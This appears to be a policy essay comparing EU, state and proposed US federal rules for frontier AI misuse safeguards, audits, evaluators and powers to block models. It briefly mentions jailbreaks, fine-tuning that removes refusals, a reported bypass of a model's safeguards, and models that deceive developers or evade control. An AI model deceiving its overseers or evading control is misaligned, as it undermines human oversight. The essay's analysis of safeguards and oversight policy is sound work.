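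A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, allows a safety margin, and releases a model only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable. It sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. Its safeguards also have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how it releases the model. A signatory that published Heron's weights therefore could not rely much on refusals, because anyone could remove them with further training.

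The duty is less strict than it appears because each company writes its own criteria. If Heron's developer sets its limit at 25 expected deaths a year and estimates 21, it has met its criterion. To object, the Commission would have to argue that 25 is too many or that the estimate is too low, and no official figure exists to support the first argument. Still, the developer has to defend its limit to an authority that can reject it, which none of the state laws requires.

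The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of annual turnover, which is €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the rules.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

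California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, was amended ten times between March and August 2024, according to LegiPlex's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required annual independent audits and a way to shut the model down, and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

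Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions, whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting.

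Newsom's objection about size can't fully explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two bills differ far more in what they require. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

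California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessment and protection against theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

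One of the ten subjects is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model. The developer only has to describe this review and carry it out as described. This comes close to requiring adequate mitigations, but SB 53 sets no standard that the mitigations themselves must meet.

The law also covers less misuse than its $1 billion damage threshold might suggest. Expert-level help from a model is enough to meet the definition for CBRN weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company seems to fall outside the definition, however much the model helped. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people stepped in for a handful of decisions, and a court would have to decide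 whether that was meaningful oversight. The EU's Code covers human-directed attacks too, because its cyber category includes models that make large attacks easier for people.

Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores these duties faces no fine under that clause.

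### What happened to New York's bar on release

The New York bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did require safeguards to be adequate. Its text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before releasing a model. It also prohibited any release that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model acting criminally on its own. The attorney general could seek $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction.

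An amendment later removed the safeguards duty and, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms, the prohibition. Hochul had signed the original bill after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026). It repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

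Hochul had a point that the duty was not specific enough, because without an agreed measure of safeguards a developer could not have known in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors and engineers, and a regulator could have defined "unreasonable" over several years. The amendment removed the duty instead of making it more specific.

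The change also affects what the state will learn about broken safeguards. The December text required a developer to report a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if it was evidence of increased risk. A universal jailbreak that defeated Heron's biology safeguards could have qualified. The final text, like California's, generally requires a report only after certain kinds of harm, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk. The developer would therefore have no duty to report the Heron jailbreak as an incident, even if somebody published it.

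In some other respects, New York's final law is stricter than California's. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which covers ownership, addresses and contacts. New York can penalise a developer for failing to file this statement, but the law contains no similar ban on releasing a dangerous model.

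### Illinois and the auditors

California and New York both considered requiring independent audits but dropped the requirement before enacting their laws. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill required audits from 2030. New York's bill also required them as introduced, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the text Hochul signed in December did not. The working group that advised Newsom after his veto had recommended both third-party audits and transparency.

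Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's, so the Illinois definition probably also fails to cover cyberattacks that people direct.

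An auditor can find out whether Heron's developer ran the tests it promised, which readers of its website can't. But a compliance audit doesn't strengthen the promise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the Act encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. California's law has the same provision.

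California returned to outside assessment in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says the scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws may make it easier for developers to find a competent assessor, but they don't require developers to hire one. How good such checks would be is a separate question.

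### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, assessments by an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

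The controls are meant to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The outside auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls designed to do very little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

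On paper, the signatories have agreed to outside assessment, which California's law leaves to their discretion, but nobody can fine them if they back out. They also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

### Can a company promise little and comply?

Critics argue that disclosure laws reward vagueness. Suppose Heron's developer publishes a framework that covers all ten of California's subjects but commits the company only to "apply mitigations as appropriate". A rival promises that outside experts will attack its model for 200 hours before every release. If the experts stop after 150 hours, the rival has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million. Heron's developer could skip outside testing without breaking any promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less.

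SB 53 also lets companies weaken a framework later. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not need an official's approval. Under this rule, a company could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in its own policy.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most kept discretion over important decisions, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall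 across the industry. SaferAI concluded that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept such commitments.

The percentages depend heavily on the scoring criteria, which came from an earlier proposal for how AI companies should manage risk. The researchers scored written commitments, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company's safeguards are 18% as good as they should be. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary policies, so companies may write more carefully, or more vaguely, now that a state can penalise them for a breach.

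A company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. That gap is hard to blame on unrealistic scoring criteria. Companies can evidently make firmer promises, since some of their competitors already have, but SB 53 does not require them to.

SB 53 limits how far vagueness can protect a developer. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must also summarise the results of its risk assessments. If a red team broke the safeguards in an afternoon during those assessments, an upbeat summary that left this out might be misleading. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation or a specific, substantial danger to the public, which matters most when a company's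 published account is incomplete.

So the criticism is largely right about safeguards and less so about information. A developer with weak safeguards can still comply with the law, but it takes a legal risk if it claims that they are strong.

### Why start with disclosure?

The best defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows how to write a good adequacy standard for misuse safeguards. If California had set a standard in 2024, it might have required extensive training of models to refuse harmful requests, which accounted for very little of the protection in Anthropic's later tests of its classifiers. A law that requires companies to publish their methods lets regulators compare those methods before choosing a standard. SaferAI could find the best practice in each framework only because the companies had published their frameworks.

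California's legislature accepted in SB 53's findings that transparency would not be enough. The findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and that models from smaller companies may require further legislation. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year. Governor Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

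It is unclear whether disclosure laws lead to stronger rules. Illinois added audits less than a year after California's SB 53 became law, which supports the idea that rules tighten gradually. But New York replaced a requirement that safeguards be adequate with California's disclosure model, partly because that model was available to copy. A legislature that wanted disclosure to be temporary could write an expiry date into the law or instruct a regulator to set minimum safeguards by a certain year.

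The defence also supports the content of the rules better than the size of the fines, because uncertainty about how to measure safeguards doesn't justify a low penalty for misleading the public about them. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion. Repeated violations would cost more, and a lawsuit by the state could damage the company's reputation. But the fine alone may not be enough to make a company publish an honest summary that would delay a profitable release by several weeks.

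### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to use these laws. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. SaferAI's researchers note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework, so the first case may depend on what a company meant by a word such as "appropriate".

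The US government's action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 relied on export controls, so it did not settle any of this. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

The public will also see only part of what companies report. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined details of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due in 2028.

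## Who should check the evidence and be able to block a model?

The public will see only part of what companies report, so somebody with fuller access has to check the rest. That could be the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator that the developer pays, or a government agency. Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a check finds problems. Under the most detailed bills before Congress, the government could block a model only by showing that it is dangerous. Until it did, a developer that had failed to show its safeguards were adequate could keep selling the model.

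### Company staff, hired evaluators and government testers

| Who checks | Access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Complete | Know the model best, but may lack weapons expertise | None | Nothing leaves the company |
| Paid outside evaluators | Whatever a contract or law gives them | Varies, and the field is young | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Each evaluator is another possible leak |
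| Government testers | By agreement, unless a law compels it | Can draw on classified knowledge | Free of the company, but exposed to political pressure | Can handle state secrets, but may publish little |

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments published in June, says that "self-assessment is not enough" but acknowledges that there is no mature field of independent evaluators yet. It would keep the developer's own tests and add at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would use the developer's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report, question its staff, and publish a review saying whether it agrees with the developer's risk estimate.

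An outside check can fail just because the evaluator has poor access, as happened when OpenAI gave AISI a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5. An evaluator with a legal right of access could have insisted on getting the correct version before release.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create such a right. Under the US House text, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The very largest would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not get it softened first. The developer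 would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the response was good enough.

This comes closer than any of the state laws to an independent judgement of adequacy, but the bill sets no separate fine for having safeguards that the verifier considers inadequate. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports. The Under Secretary's regulations would also have to state when corrective action is mandatory. The checks would start slowly, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier.

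Government testers are hardest to replace where the relevant knowledge is secret, as it is for nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that a government agency could ideally do the whole evaluation, including estimating the remaining risk, and might eventually replace private evaluators. Senator Amy Klobuchar wants any Senate agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts. Who runs the tests was a main dispute in the Senate talks, according to Stan. However, government testing does not guarantee that the evidence will be made public. The public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict on Claude Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, without an account of how CAISI had tested them.

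### What European regulators can't yet compare

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to send their assessments of biological risk to a regulator, the AI Office. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the rules leave companies considerable discretion over how they test for this risk and what they tell the office.

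The Office can't easily compare companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For example, a company could report the novices' gain in the trial by Zhang and colleagues as 12 percentage points, three and a half times the accuracy, or 4.16 times the odds. If Heron's developer chose the first format and a rival with the same evidence chose the last, Heron would appear safer.

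GovAI also finds that companies have mostly evaluated the standard public version of a model and have considered trusted access less consistently. This gap is serious because vetted users get the abilities that the public version blocks. The Office also knows little about how companies monitor new findings about biological risk, before or after release, or who in the company has to act on them. For example, it could receive a sound assessment of Heron in March but not learn about a universal jailbreak found in June.

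GovAI makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include testing trusted access, setting up incident reporting after release, and reporting both how well safeguards resist misuse and, in a standard format, uplift. It also wants each capability threshold tied to a response set in advance, so that a company can't decide what a bad result means after seeing it. Some of these changes would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code of Practice. A standard format could keep attention on a poor measure while the science is still changing, so the Office would have to revise it often.

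### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer that can choose its evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Suppose five firms are licensed to assess Heron, and four would find its safeguards inadequate. If the developer knows which firm is the exception, it can hire that firm and pass every time. The other four then have a reason to relax their standards, because strict firms lose customers.

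Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. If the agency chose at random among the five firms, Heron would have a 20% chance of getting the lenient one, and a 4% chance of getting it twice in a row if the agency drew again after six months. Random assignment works less well if only two firms have staff who can test biology safeguards and one of them has a conflict of interest.

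Another proposal is for companies to pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so that no company could reward a lenient report with another contract. The companies might still jointly press for cuts to the fund's budget, which is a reason for the government to set the contributions. Anthropic also proposes that evaluators disclose their shareholdings and funding, and wait for a period before taking jobs with developers.

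According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Anthropic's later draft bill would let companies pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would forbid a bonus for passing Heron, but an evaluator may still hope that passing it will help get its contract renewed.

The FRONTIER Act also lets the developer choose its verifier. Its main protection against careless verification is that a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. If Heron adds a 2% chance of an attack each year, it would take about 50 years on average for an attack to expose a careless verifier, which is far too long to wait. The government would therefore have to find mistakes sooner, and the bill lets the Under Secretary order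 extra assessments at any time to test earlier findings.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might be willing to do the work, because one missed weakness could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a financial reason to be careful, so the extra assessments matter more.

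### Who would have to prove what?

Evidence about safeguards will often be inconclusive, so the burden of proof could decide many cases. Suppose an evaluator estimates that Heron's uplift is between 2 and 80 expected deaths a year, and the legal limit is 25. This estimate doesn't show whether the uplift is above or below the limit, so Heron stays off the market if the developer must show that it is below, and stays on sale if the government must show that it is above.

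The FRONTIER Act would put the burden of justifying a block on the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

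This leaves a gap between the bill's two standards. A verifier could conclude that Heron's risks outweigh its benefits but that no catastrophe is impending. Its report would embarrass the developer but would not give the Secretary grounds for an emergency order. The size of the gap would depend on how courts read "impending". A 2% annual chance of 1,000 deaths is a constant risk, but many judges would hesitate to call the deaths impending.

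Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a proposal closer to a duty to show safeguards. Their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators also debated letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government would be able to block models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. When the talks stalled in late September, the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government should have, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

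Anthropic would have to obey any such law, so its proposals deserve the same suspicion as any company's advice on its own regulation. Its June framework offers lawmakers several options, some of them demanding. An agency could prohibit new releases if a developer had not completed the required reports, had hired an unqualified evaluator or had given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The developer would have to produce credible evidence, but the agency would have to show that one of these conditions applied.

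The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October is narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington of that risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no other agency could suspend the model. A developer that tested too little might pay a fine, but its model would stay on sale unless somebody else found evidence of danger.

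The draft also allows a block only for dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade control. Help with a nerve agent or a radiological device would not justify one, however many people might die. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a company policy, so OpenAI decides whether the evidence is good enough. Before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, which put the burden on showing that the model was safe. But a company policy gives no court or agency the power to overrule OpenAI's decision.

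| Proposal | What would justify a block | Who must prove what | Courts | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk, including from CBRN and cyber weapons | Commerce must show danger | Review of final orders | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft | A model the government judges unsafe | Developer may have to prove reasonable steps | Company can challenge a block | Overrides state AI laws |
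| Anthropic's June framework | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Developer must produce evidence, and the agency must show a violation | May require the agency to sue | Overrides only if federal rules are at least as strong as its strongest proposals |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk from biology, cyber or loss of control | Commerce must show danger | Only a judge can suspend a model | Overrides some state rules |
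| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's own judgement | OpenAI must satisfy itself | No role | No effect |

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain serious incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The government would then have concrete evidence to justify its order, but some of the harm would already have happened. A shutdown could still stop further cyberattacks, though it would do little against a pathogen that someone had already released.

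### Should federal rules replace state ones?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The list does not include a plain duty to have adequate safeguards, so a state might still be able to enact one. But the state could not require developers to get an outside party's approval before release.

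Technology companies want one national rule because complying with many different ones is expensive. Their trade group, the CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That count covers every kind of AI law. Only the three states' laws address catastrophic risk, and they are nearly alike. The group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

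The bill grew out of a longer draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Courts or officials would have to decide which laws are weaker. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is clearly weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, but a state law that required better audits and allowed slower reports would be harder to rank.

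The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites a Politico report that Obernolte, a Republican, had not signed on and that Trahan, a Democrat, might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

### After the November elections

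Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take over in January. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January has to start again, so Lieu wants a vote on his before then. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

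The new majority makes a federal law more likely, but in early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether that law should override state standards. Ideas under discussion include federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation.

President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, could veto any bill Congress passes. If every member voted and all Democrats supported an override, it would also need the votes of 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to bring a bill to a vote. Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground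 on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A bill limited to catastrophic risk probably has the best chance of passing, but agreement on that subject would not settle who bears the burden of proof.

### Could a government abuse the power?

A government that can stop a dangerous model could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives this fear some basis, because the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. The June decision may not have been political, since Amazon's researchers had found a real way past the safeguards. But the export controls the government used gave outsiders little chance to judge its reasons.

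A law written for this purpose could limit the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, inform Congress within three days of any order, and lift an order once the risk had passed. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model outside the Act's process on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction might have prevented the June suspension, but an official could get around it by citing another reason, such as espionage.

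The bill's weak point is the provisional order. Courts could not review it until the Secretary issued a final order, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. In the meantime, the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would hold the hearing. A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5's suspension. The Secretary could therefore repeat what happened in June, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge.

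Anthropic's October draft would prevent this by requiring a judge's approval first. The company has an obvious interest in that rule after its own experience, but the rule would also protect its competitors. The drawback is delay, which matters most for cyberattacks. Anthropic's June framework offers a sensible compromise. An agency could act at once in an emergency, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

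Courts can't so easily correct the opposite abuse, in which an agency ignores an evaluation that found a favoured company's model dangerous, because the people at risk might never learn of it. Publishing evaluators' findings helps, because critics could then ask why the agency had blocked one model but left an equally dangerous one on sale.

### Free speech

American developers could challenge some of these rules under the First Amendment, which protects publishing as well as speaking. The nearest precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided it. The case suggests that a judge may allow a narrow ban on publication when the danger is grave, but that the ban does little good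 once the material appears elsewhere.

The objection is strongest against a ban on publishing model weights, which resembles a ban on publishing a text. It is weaker against requiring a commercial service to run a classifier, because that rule targets detailed help with weapons and leaves people free to discuss them.

Compulsory disclosure could also be challenged in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer might similarly argue that the government can't make it publish its opinion of its model's dangers. A law that required Heron's developer to report test results, such as how many hours a red team needed, would be easier to defend than one that required it to call Heron dangerous.

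### Do the rules protect large companies?

Regulation can entrench the biggest companies, because they can spread the expense of lawyers and evaluators over more customers. The bills' size thresholds largely address this concern.

| Proposal | Who owes the main duties |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frameworks and audits | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
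| FRONTIER Act, independent verifier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
| Anthropic's June framework | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing to train the system, and at least $500 million in revenue from it the year before |

The FRONTIER Act also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's framework only to those trained with more than 10^25. Assuming an annual audit costs $2 million, a company that barely qualifies as a "large developer" would pay about 0.6% of its yearly AI spending for it. A university laboratory or a small start-up would not have to pay for one.

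The thresholds are more likely to let dangerous models through than to drive small competitors out of business. Suppose a start-up spends $2 billion a year on AI and has no revenue yet. Anthropic's framework would cover it if its model were large enough, but the FRONTIER Act would not count it as a large developer, because a large developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits. Under the Act, the start-up would have to file basic reports and could receive an emergency order, but no outsider would have to examine its safeguards.

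The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense. That would cover small developers of dangerous models, which would strengthen the objection about competition. A shared fund could reduce the burden on these developers by paying for their evaluations.

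### Delays to useful models

Every week that Heron stays off the market may hurt honest users. A drug researcher may lose time, and a network owner may not find a flaw before a criminal does. This is a good reason not to make developers wait for an overworked agency. It applies much less to the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer publish its report on the day of release while the verifier worked on its own schedule.

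A block would still harm users, but it need not cover the whole model. While the export controls in June cut off everyone, the Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, or make it depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. For example, an order could suspend Heron's help with virology until a new classifier was running, without affecting accountants and programmers.

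In the earlier Heron example, safeguards cut the uplift from 49.5 to 21 expected deaths a year. If installing them took three weeks, releasing Heron first would add about 1.6 expected deaths compared with waiting. If the agency held Heron back for three weeks and then approved it unchanged, the delay would postpone the risk, but the public would lose the benefits for that time.

### Evidence that helps attackers

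A detailed account of how a red team beat Heron's safeguards would also serve as instructions for beating them. Even a list of what the classifiers failed to catch would help an attacker decide where to start. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep such details secret, but they can also use it as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their safety methods from public reports if they described what kind of material they had removed and why. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the verifier's full report, and either could challenge a redaction as too broad. Anthropic would similarly have the evaluator say publicly whether the company's redactions were appropriate, and outsiders should be able to reach roughly the same view of the risk as someone who had read everything.

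Much of the useful evidence can be public without teaching anyone how to attack a model. A report could state that an expert needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, that it unlocked every cyber request tested, and that the developer had not yet confirmed a fix. Only the developer, its evaluator and the agency would need to receive the method. After fixing the weakness in a hosted model, the developer could release more detail, unless the method still worked on a competitor's model or on weights people had already downloaded.

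Keeping the details within fewer organizations also makes each one a more attractive target for theft. An evaluator that works for several developers might have working attacks on all of their models and access to versions without safeguards. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect such access according to the damage a theft could do, so a small evaluation firm might need security close to that of the companies it checks. This would raise the price of each evaluation and reduce the number of firms that could do it, which would make random assignment harder.
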